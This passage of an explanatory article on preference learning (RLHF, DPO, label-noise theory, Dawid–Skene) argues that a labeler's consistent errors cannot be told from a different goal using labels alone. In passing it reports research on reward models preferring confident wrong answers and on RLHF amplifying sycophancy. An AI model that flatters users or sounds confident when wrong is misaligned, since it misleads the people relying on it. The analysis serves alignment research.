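# Why consistent labeler error cannot be told from a different goal by labels alone

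## Labels, goals and two kinds of error

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down what they want a system to do, so they collect judgments instead. A labeler, which can be a person or a model, approves an output or picks the better of two. Each recorded judgment is a label, and a training procedure makes the system produce more of what the labels favor. The target is the goal that the labels should convey. If a clinic asks nurses to rate answers to patients' questions because it wants medically correct answers, medical correctness is the target.

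Labeling mistakes that vary from one judgment to the next mostly cancel out as more labels are collected. But a labeler who makes the same mistake on the same kind of item every time produces the same labels as an accurate labeler with a different goal, so no one can tell from the labels alone which of the two wrote them. This problem predates machine learning and arises whenever someone tries to infer a person's goals from their choices.

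### How labels train a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. They then show labelers a prompt with two answers, ask which is better, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They ask for comparisons because, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Finally, they train the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Despite the method's name, preference labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted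 language model or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a labeler prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

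Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding ten to every answer's reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of comparisons can fix the absolute level of reward. This ambiguity is harmless because the highest-scoring answer stays the same. Being unable to tell a consistent labeler error from a different goal is worse, because which answer is best depends on which of the two it is.

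A shorter route skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The standard version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Liu and colleagues derive from the same formula. Call the model's rule for answering its policy: π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Let π₀ be the policy before this stage of training and τ the weight of the penalty for drifting. The policy that best trades reward against drift satisfies

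r(x, y) = τ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + τ log Z(x),

where Z depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to one prompt and Z drops out. What remains is how much more the training has raised the probability of one answer than of the other, and that quantity can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward difference.

The labels need not be comparisons. Kahneman–Tversky optimization, one of the methods that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) bring under one framework in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. The choice among these methods matters little here. They all get their signal about the target from the labels, so a consistent mistake in the labels is part of that signal.

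### Random and systematic error

A bathroom scale with random error might show 69.8, 70.3, 70.1, 69.6 and 70.2 kilograms when the same person steps on it five times. The readings scatter around the true weight, and their average tends to get closer to it as the number of readings grows. A labeler whose finger slips on one answer in twenty also makes random errors. If she labeled the same answer enough times, the majority of her labels would match her real verdict.

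A scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a systematic error, so averaging a thousand readings gives a very precise but wrong weight. A labeler makes a systematic error by repeating the same mistake on the same kind of item, for instance by treating any spelling mistake as proof that the medical content is wrong.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random error. It assumes that a labeler sometimes picks the answer with the lower reward, and does so more often when the two rewards are close. It has no term for systematic error, so any consistent error becomes part of the fitted reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a small example, based on the hypothesis that stressful working conditions shift what labelers prefer. This is still only a hypothesis (most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation,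 a related job) and the paper's numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any error in a consistent direction.

Suppose that unaffected labelers split evenly between two answers, and that a fifth of the labels come from people whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first. The first answer's overall share of choices rises from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits this share exactly gives it a reward about 0.12 higher than the second answer's. Errors in no particular direction would average out as the data grew, but here more data only make the estimate of 0.12 more precise.

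### Two labelers of health answers

A company is training a model to answer health questions, and labelers approve or reject its answers one at a time.

Ruth wants correct answers, but she has no medical training and no time to look anything up, so she treats a confident tone as the sign of correctness. She approves every confident answer and rejects every answer that hedges. Tom wants answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, perhaps because he is choosing lines for an actor who plays a doctor. He never misjudges tone.

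Suppose the question is whether antibiotics cure a cold. They do not: viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria.

| Answer | What both labelers do | Given what Ruth wants | Given what Tom wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, they don't." | Approve | Right | Right |
| "Yes, a short course clears it up." | Approve | Mistake | Right |
| "I'm not certain, but probably not." | Reject | Mistake | Right |
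| "I'm not certain, but perhaps they do." | Reject | Right | Right |

Ruth gets two of the four wrong by her own standard and Tom gets none wrong by his, yet they hand in identical sheets.

Ruth is an exaggerated case of a real problem. The chapter on preference data in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for something close to this. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the outputs, and carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in the assertive texts.

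In the same data, ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. The researchers could not tell whether assertive answers tend to be better or whether raters perceive good answers as assertive, which is a small version of the Ruth-and-Tom problem.

Labelers may dislike hedging more than they like certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of certainty and doubt in several public preference datasets. Phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were, if anything, slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%). So were expressions of doubt (5.02% against 4.47%), and in direct comparisons labelers preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. These differences are small, but reward models show a much larger one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*,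 added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers and scored them with five reward models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, even though hedging improves a wrong answer. When the researchers hedged the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy in picking it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average. So "confident" in Ruth's case is best read as "unhedged", which includes plain statements.

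The evidence on health questions is mixed. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 people without medical expertise to judge answers from doctors and from a language model. Practicing physicians had graded the model's answers for accuracy, and participants found the low-accuracy ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. This shows that lay labelers miss medical errors, which is half of Ruth's problem, but not that they go by tone.

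Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found signs that they don't. The 115 people in their survey trusted inaccurate chatbot advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, while tone made little difference. The survey is a weak test of tone, though, because its 15 scenarios did not vary tone independently of accuracy, and participants mostly thought the chatbot confident however it phrased things. Still, it is a fair reminder that few people are as helpless as Ruth, and that real labelers catch some errors and miss others. The example includes only the errors that labelers miss consistently, and has Ruth miss them every time so that it is easy to follow.

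### What unlimited labels could reveal

A scale reads 72 kilograms. Either the scale is accurate and the person on it weighs 72, or it adds two kilograms and the person weighs 70. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they give every possible observation of some agreed kind the same probability. If the only observations allowed are this person's readings on this scale, the two hypotheses about the scale are observationally equivalent, and no number of readings can show which is correct.

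A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The person's weight is not identifiable from the scale's readings, but the weight gained since last month is, assuming the scale's error has stayed the same.

In economics, an unknown quantity is not identifiable if two different values of it could both fit everything "knowable from unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have" (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). A larger sample won't help. The textbook example is supply and demand. Figures for pig iron once seemed to show buyers demanding more as the price rose. In 1915 Philip Wright recognized that the line through those figures was the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand.

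Each observed price and quantity is a point where the supply and demand curves cross, and collecting more years of data gives only more crossings. Data on buyers' incomes can help tell the curves apart, but only if we assume that income shifts demand and not supply. Lewbel holds that identification always needs some such model of how the data arose, even in an experiment.

What can an observer learn about the target from labels alone? Suppose the observer can see the labeler approve or reject every possible answer to every health question, any number of times. These labels determine the probability that she approves each answer. The observer has no other information, such as an interview with the labeler, a second verdict after she has looked the answer up, or prior knowledge of the mistakes she tends to make.

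A doctor who reads through the approvals will see that many of the approved answers are wrong, but cannot tell from the approvals whether the labeler misjudged those answers or did not care whether they were correct. The doctor can still use the approvals to predict how this labeler will respond to the next answer, which is enough for some purposes.

### Why the answer matters

If the aim is to imitate the labeler, the difference between Ruth and Tom doesn't matter. A model that predicts Ruth's labels also predicts Tom's, and both will approve of what it writes.

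The difference begins to matter when a system could do better than its labelers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in an essay on what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this simplified problem far from solved.

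A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person, even though a more accurate model is usually better in machine learning. To improve on the person, the system needs an account of the person's mistakes, which specifies which parts of the behavior to keep and which to discard. A crude account has been good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

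The company's model might come to have far more medical knowledge than its labelers. If it works for Ruth, it should withhold the confident falsehood about antibiotics that she would have approved, and it should say when the evidence is unclear, even if she disapproves. If it works for Tom, each of those departures is a failure. Better prediction of the labels does not show which judgments the model should depart from, because a model that mistakes Ruth for Tom still predicts all of her labels correctly.

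## How an error and a different goal produce the same labels

Ruth and Tom are one example of a general problem. Any set of labels fits any target if we assume the labeler made certain mistakes, and it is easy to work out which ones. The method differs slightly for approvals, comparisons and judgments that depend on the labeler's beliefs.

### Approvals and rejections

A target assigns a verdict, approve or reject, to each item. For any target and any sheet of approvals and rejections, a labeler who wants that target would produce that sheet by erring on exactly the items where the sheet and the target disagree. No other set of errors would produce it, because adding or removing an error would change a label.

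If only correctness and tone matter, there are four types of health answer, since each answer is correct or incorrect and confident or hedged. A target approves or rejects each type, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible targets. Ruth and Tom both approve the two confident types and reject the two hedged ones. For each of the 16 targets, exactly one pattern of errors would produce these labels. Here are five of the targets.

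| What the labeler might want | What she would have to misjudge |
|---|---|
| Confident answers | Nothing |
| Answers that are both correct and confident | Incorrect confident answers |
| Correct answers | Correct hedged answers and incorrect confident ones |
| Any answer at all | Both hedged types |
| Hedged answers | All four types |

Before seeing any labels, an observer must consider 16 targets and 16 error patterns, which make 256 combinations. The labels eliminate 240 of these, but the remaining 16 include every target once. The observer has learned which mistakes each target would imply, but nothing about which target is the labeler's. With 1,000 separate answers instead of four types, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ targets, and all of them remain possible for the same reason.

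### Comparisons

A labeler's choices between answers depend on everything that sways her, including things she doesn't want to be swayed by. Comparisons seem more informative because, under the Bradley–Terry model, how often an answer is chosen shows the size of the reward gap, but a gap inferred this way reflects those unwanted influences too.

Suppose Ann values correctness at 2 points and confidence at 0, but a confident tone always sways her by 1 point. She chooses based on the sum of reward and bias. A correct hedged answer gets 2 + 0 = 2 and an incorrect confident one gets 0 + 1 = 1, so she picks the correct one with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. Ben has no bias, but he values correctness at 2 and confidence at 1, so his totals are also 2 and 1 and he also picks the correct answer 73% of the time. Carla dislikes a confident tone, valuing it at −1, but it sways her by 2 points, so its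 net effect on her is also 1 point.

| Answer | Ann: reward + bias | Ben: reward + bias | Carla: reward + bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Correct, hedged | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Incorrect, confident | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Incorrect, hedged | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The totals agree in every row, so the three labelers choose the same answer from every possible pair. But Ben's ideal answer is correct and confident, Carla's is correct and hedged, and Ann is indifferent between the two.

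Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove the general version. Let δ(y) be 1 if answer y has some feature, such as a confident tone, and 0 if not, and let θ measure how far that feature sways the labeler. Their model is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) + θδ(y₁) − r(x, y₂) − θδ(y₂)).

Adding any number c to the reward of every answer that has the feature and subtracting c from θ leaves every probability unchanged. When many labelers vote on overlapping comparisons, the votes determine how much more biased one labeler is than another, but the bias they all share can still be moved into the reward. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the labels do not determine c, and that choosing it is a normative decision.

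Developers make that choice even if they never think about it. Ordinary DPO is the special case in which θ is zero for everyone, so it treats everything that sways labelers as something the labelers want. Moving c from the bias to the reward multiplies the trained model's odds of giving an answer with the feature, rather than the same answer without it, by e^(c/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting. With c = 1, the factor is 7.4 for τ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1.

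To measure the effect, Ferrara and colleagues took answers from a public dataset, signed each with a first name, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favored women's names. Before training, two language models signed as a woman about half the time. After DPO, they did so with probability 0.96 or more. When the researchers declared the name a source of bias and trained with the extra term, the probability was between 0.49 and 0.55. This correction depended on the declaration, because the same votes would also fit annotators who sincerely wanted answers signed by women.

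A preference for longer answers is easier to defend than a preference for a signature. The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. In it, an answer at least one and a half times as long as its rival wins about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Annotators may be mistaking length for quality, or they may want the extra detail. DPO made one model's answers 96 tokens (word fragments) longer on average and another's 68 tokens longer, and the bias term removed about half of the increase. We can't tell from the votes whether half was the right amount. Ferrara and colleagues say that length has no natural target, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

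The feature that sways a labeler can also depend on the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes labelers who favor answers that agree with the view expressed in the prompt. Balancing the prompts between both sides of a debate does not cancel this preference, because the labelers favor agreement on either side, and a reward model can still learn that agreement is good. The paper treats the preference as a bias, but a company that sells a companionship chatbot might want that behavior, and its accurate labelers would choose the same answers.

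Ann, Ben and Carla disagree about which answer is best, which makes this ambiguity worse than the harmless one about the absolute level of reward. Ambiguity about the scale of the rewards is also harmless, because it doesn't affect the ranking. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that if the amount of noise in the choices is unknown, multiplying all the rewards and the noise by the same positive number changes no prediction.

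Labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, so their labels don't determine how high the rewards for one prompt are relative to those for another. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) describe a similar limit in economics. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, they argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers. For example, a diner's orders show how she ranks the dishes on the menu, but not whether she is glad to be in that restaurant.

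### Mistaken beliefs

A labeler can also reason correctly from a false belief. Suppose Dana is deciding whether to accept a piece of code. Working code is worth 1 to her and broken code −1. She thinks this code has a 0.9 chance of working, but the true chance is 0.3. Under her belief, the code's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Her colleague Eli knows the true chance that the code works, which is 0.3. To him working code is worth 3 and broken code −1/7, so the expected utility is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−1/7) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These values would be reasonable if, for example, he tests all code before using it, so that a failure takes a minute of his time and a success saves him a day.

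Suppose Eli and Dana each choose between this code and no code, which is worth 0. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that each will accept the code 69% of the time. Eli is right to favor it, but Dana is making an error. At the true chance, the code is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 by her own values, and she would have accepted it only 40% of the time if she had known that chance.

Each of Eli's utilities equals Dana's multiplied by the probability she assigns and divided by the true probability: 1 × 0.9/0.3 = 3, and −1 × 0.1/0.7 = −1/7. This works for any belief, as long as everything the labeler thinks possible really is possible. Decision theorists know the problem from cases such as health insurance, where money may be worth more or less to a person who is ill. If there is no limit on how the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, a person's choices do not determine her probabilities.

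One pair of utilities may not reproduce Dana's labels for a whole batch of code, though. If Dana also gives a 0.9 chance to a program whose true chance is 0.6, Eli needs utilities of 1.5 and −1/4 to match her on that program. An observer who knows the true chances, and assumes that working code is worth the same in every program, can rule Eli out. But another goal still fits the labels. A coding counterpart to Tom could directly value whatever made Dana optimistic, such as tidy comments, and not care whether the code runs.

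*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators' false beliefs misled training. People judged videos of a simulated robot hand, and some approved because they thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré model such feedback as a sum over features, where each term is how strongly the evaluator believes a feature is present times how much she likes it. A false belief and an unusual preference can give the same total, and their method for recovering how much she likes each feature assumes that her beliefs are known.

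Labelers often see only part of what a system does, so their labels also depend on what they expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models them as adding the rewards of the steps they see to the value they expect to follow. Only the total affects their choice, so the same label can come from a high value for the visible steps or from optimism about what comes next.

That optimism may be about the system's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A labeler who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives less well than she expected, her label may lead it off the cliff. Anyone who saw her label but did not know her belief might conclude that she cares more about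 speed than safety.

Dandekar and colleagues use a preference model in which labelers judge each step by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would usually do at that point, assuming that the agent then carries on as the labeler imagines. They prove that if a labeler misjudges the value of one step by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. For γ = 0.9, this limit is 10δ. The proof needs strong assumptions, namely that labels are noiseless and that the agent learns about each situation separately and obeys every label.

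They also simulated the effect on a small grid with cliffs. An agent that executed its moves perfectly earned 7.92 on average when the simulated labeler knew this, and 3.49 when the labeler expected one random move in ten. But when the agent did make one random move in ten, a labeler who knew this got worse results (1.47) than one who thought the agent moved perfectly (3.11).

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about ability change their labels. They randomly assigned participants to watch a simulated car drive well, to watch it drift across lanes and crash, or to watch no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed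 significantly from the no-video group, and the analysis used only participants' highest-confidence answers. Because the videos were assigned at random, there is no reason to think the groups wanted different things from a car, but judging by the labels alone, one group would seem to care more about caution.

### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

Bayes' rule shows why collecting more labels cannot help an observer tell Ruth from Tom. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing some labels equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the labels' probabilities under the two hypotheses. Any given sheet of labels is as probable from Ruth as from Tom, so the ratio is 1. An observer who starts out thinking Ruth is nine times as likely as Tom still thinks so after a million labels.

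Watching a person learn over time need not help distinguish error from a different goal, as Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention*, even though we might expect mistakes to show up in how she responds to experience. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and she updates her beliefs after each outcome. To choose, she draws a guess at each option's success rate from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess.

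Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 80% of the time seems to her to succeed 90% of the time, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. One that succeeds 30% of the time seems to succeed 65% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 90% and 65% of the time would make any sequence of choices, of any length, with the same probability as she does. No method that uses only the choices can tell the two users apart better than a coin toss.

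The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and that the observer never sees the outcomes. It covers a bias that works the same way whatever the user currently believes. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe.

### What label-noise theory proves

Statisticians study a closely related problem called label noise. Each item has a true label, but the learner receives a label that may be wrong and must find the rule that best predicts the true labels.

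Random error does no lasting harm here either, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The chance of error can vary from item to item, as long as wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections are equally likely on each one. If one kind of error is more likely than the other, the errors can do lasting harm.

In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) let the chance of error depend on both the item and its true label. For each item, the labeler has one chance of rejecting it if it deserves approval and another of approving it if it does not. They require only that these two chances add up to at most some number ρ below 1, so an item is always more likely to be approved if it deserves approval than if it does not. Even so, for every learning method and every number of labels, there is a case in which the method's expected error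 rate is at least ρ/16 above the best possible rate.

The proof builds two worlds that produce identical labels. Take ρ = 0.5 and a kind of answer that labelers approve half the time. In one world, labelers are harsh. Two thirds of these answers deserve approval, but labelers wrongly reject a quarter of those, so they approve 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the total. In the other, labelers are lenient. Only one third of the answers deserve approval, but labelers approve all of those and a quarter of the rest, which is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of the total. The best rule approves this kind of answer if labelers are harsh and rejects it if they are lenient, but no number of labels can show which is true.

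With ρ = 0.5, the floor of ρ/16 is about 3 percentage points. It holds even if we assume a limit on how many items are close calls and the existence of anchor points, which are items whose true label is certain. Both assumptions help with simpler kinds of noise. Ruth's errors are worse than any the theorem allows, because she approves every confident falsehood, which alone brings the sum of her error chances on those answers to 1.

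Im and Grigas also prove an upper limit: a learner that treats all the labels as correct has an error rate at most 3ρ above that of the best rule available to it, apart from a term that shrinks to zero as the data grow. The gap between ρ/16 and 3ρ is wide, and once ρ exceeds one third, the upper limit is above 100% and rules nothing out. Together, the two results show that the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the noise.

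*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) locates the damage more exactly by comparing, for each item, how clearly the labels favor one class with how clearly the truth does. The ratio of the two, called the relative signal strength, is zero wherever the most common label is wrong. If the signal is weak or absent on a share ε of items and there are K classes, no method can guarantee an additional error rate below (1 − 1/K)ε. Trusting the labels adds at most ε, apart from terms that shrink with more data.

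The best possible guarantee is between 5 and 10 percentage points of additional error when approve-or-reject labels are consistently wrong on one answer in ten. A learner could reach 5 only by identifying the tenth with unreliable labels and guessing at random there. Trusting the labels works well on the other nine tenths. Zhu and colleagues ignored the noise in CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs that people had labeled with errors, and got the best results on that benchmark at the time.

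Errors unrelated to the item can also prevent a learner from distinguishing error from a different goal if the learner does not know how common the errors are. Suppose a quarter of all answers are correct and a quarter are long. Labelers approve 55% of the long answers and 35% of the short ones, and the learner sees one label per answer.

| | Generous labelers | Careless labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers they approve | 100% | 70% |
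| Incorrect answers they approve | 20% | 30% |
| Long answers that are correct | 44% | 63% |
| Short answers that are correct | 19% | 13% |
| Best verdict on long answers | Reject | Approve |

Both columns reproduce the approval rates exactly, and in both, a quarter of all answers are correct. So even an observer who knows that share cannot tell whether a long answer is more likely to be right or wrong.

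Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* that this is the usual situation. They assume that the chance of error depends only on the true label, that the observer knows how common each true label is, and that errors are rare enough to keep the labels informative. The observer can then identify the best rule from the noisy labels only if there are exactly two classes and both are equally common. In that case, the rule is to approve any kind of answer that labelers approve at least as often as they approve answers overall. But the observer cannot confirm from the noisy labels that the classes are equally common, and has to know it from another source.

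Stronger assumptions restore identifiability. If the observer knew that some answers were correct, the approval rate for those would give the rate for all correct answers, since the error rate is assumed to be the same for each. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show that labels alone suffice if the log-odds between the true classes are a linear function of known features and none of those features is redundant. They also show that without a restriction of this kind, an observer can redefine one class as a blend of two, adjust the error rates to match, and fit the labels just as well. Their method still assumes that errors depend only on the true label, so it does not apply to Ruth, whose errors depend on tone.

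### Errors that no utility function can imitate

Ruth's labels match Tom's because she treats each answer the same way every time. Some systematic errors are not consistent in this way. A labeler who always picks the answer shown first will choose A over B when A comes first and B over A when B comes first, and no pair of fixed rewards for A and B predicts both choices. A goal could fit both only if it included the answer's position, which nobody cares about when seeking medical advice.

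Researchers can also reduce the effect of order by shuffling it within each pair of clips, as Dandekar and colleagues did for this reason. Suppose that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and that coming first is worth another 1. A then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to 69%, compared with 73% if order had no effect. Shuffling leaves the preference a little weaker than it should be, but in the right direction.

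Preferences can also form a cycle. A labeler might choose A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is kinder. According to Raheja and Pochhi, people do this when different qualities decide different comparisons. No utility function u can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

The Bradley–Terry model allows a similar test, because it treats the log-odds of one answer beating another as the difference in their rewards. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore add up to zero. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 73% of the time each, they add up to about 3. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the model fits best when it gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts a 50% win rate in every pair instead of 73%.

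Dembo, an economist, uses cycles to detect and measure random errors in one person's choices, but notes that estimating what the person prefers always requires further assumptions about those preferences. For example, a labeler might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she has a fixed ranking, at least one of these judgments is a mistake, but it could be any of them. If she was wrong about A and B, her ranking is B, C, A. If she was wrong about B and C, it is C, A, B, and if she was wrong about C and A, it is A, B, C. Each answer comes first in one of these rankings. The other three rankings require two mistakes each, so all six remain possible, and each implies exactly one set of mistakes.

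## What more labelers can settle

If we can't tell from one labeler's labels whether she made mistakes or had a different goal, an obvious remedy is to ask more people. This works very well when labelers make mistakes independently. Suppose nine such labelers each judge 80% of answers correctly. The majority is wrong only if at least five of them misjudge the same answer, which happens about 2% of the time. More generally, the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

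But suppose all nine judge by tone, as Ruth does, and misjudge the same fifth of the answers. Each is still right 80% of the time, and so is the majority. Nine thousand such labelers would be no more accurate than one, although their unanimous votes would look like overwhelming evidence.

### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Agreement between labelers can also show how reliable each of them is, even if nobody knows the correct label for any item. Dawid and Skene developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for use on patient records, which contain many errors of measurement.

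In their model, each item has a true class that nobody observes. Each labeler has a confusion matrix, a table giving her probability of choosing each label for items of each true class. The labels must also be independent given the true class. For example, once we know that an answer is correct, learning that one labeler approved it must not change the probability that another will. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption, and describes the model as a simplification that has long been widely used in crowdsourcing.

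A simple case shows how this works. Three labelers approve or reject answers, and each is as accurate on correct answers as on incorrect ones. Let their accuracies be p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let A₁₂ be the share of answers on which the first two agree. If their errors are independent,

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1),

and the same holds for the other pairs. Suppose the agreement rates are A₁₂ = 74%, A₁₃ = 66% and A₂₃ = 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. The other accuracies come out as 0.8 and 0.7.

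Dawid and Skene handled the general case with an algorithm called expectation-maximization. It estimates the true classes from the votes, uses those classes to estimate each labeler's confusion matrix, uses the matrices to improve the class estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three labelers who are usually wrong would therefore agree with one another exactly as often as three who are usually right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the general rule that, with two classes, exchanging the classes along with each labeler's error rates leaves the probabilities of the labels unchanged. The data therefore determine the classes only up to swapping their names. We can usually fix the names by assuming that a particular labeler is right more often than wrong,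 but that assumption has to come from something other than the votes.

### How many labels are enough

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) showed in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that with C classes, the true classes and the error rates are identifiable, up to renaming the classes, if and only if each item has at least 2C − 1 labels. They treat the labels on an item as independent draws whose probabilities depend only on its hidden true class. For approvals and rejections, C is 2, so three labels per item is the minimum that suffices.

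Here are two accounts of the same pool of answers.

| | Half are correct | About a third are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 36% |
| Chance of approving a correct answer | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of approving an incorrect answer | 20% | 27.5% |
| Two labels: both approve | 34% | 34% |
| Two labels: they disagree | 32% | 32% |
| Three labels: all approve | 26.0% | 27.6% |

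With two labels per answer, no amount of data can tell these accounts apart. With three, the difference between 26.0% and 27.6% eventually shows.

The number of labels needed grows quickly with the number of classes, and pictures sorted into 1,000 classes would need 1,999 labels each. Nguyen and colleagues avoid collecting that many by generating extra labels from those of similar items, assuming that people label similar items similarly. This can reduce random errors, but it would not help with Ruth, because the items most similar to a confident falsehood may well be other confident falsehoods, which she also approved.

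### The recovered class is what labelers agree on

This mathematics does not guarantee that the hidden class is the target. Imagine nine labelers who all judge answers by tone, and who each independently misjudge the tone of one answer in twenty. Their labels are independent given an answer's tone, but not given its correctness, because they tend to approve the same confident falsehoods. The Dawid–Skene model therefore fits these votes perfectly with two classes, confident and hedged, and estimates that each labeler is 95% accurate. A developer who named the classes "correct" and "incorrect" would have the wrong target, even though the statistics looked excellent.

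Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them with. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the example of tests that measure the same biomarker. If something other than the disease raises that biomarker, the tests will be wrong together and seem to confirm each other. Ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. Analysts can allow for it, but they need to know which tests depend on each other.

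Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider panels of language models that label items, for example as toxic or harmless. They prove that if we don't assume the models' errors are independent and have no outside information about their accuracy, the labels are compatible with any true share of toxic items from 0% to 100%, however many models take part. This is because the labels might have the same distribution for toxic and harmless items, in which case they carry no information about which items are toxic.

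Assuming that toxic items receive at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones does not help, because the numbers could still be equal. Few people would believe something so extreme of a good panel, but they would be relying on what they already know about the panel, since the votes alone do not rule it out.

### Differences between labelers, but not their average

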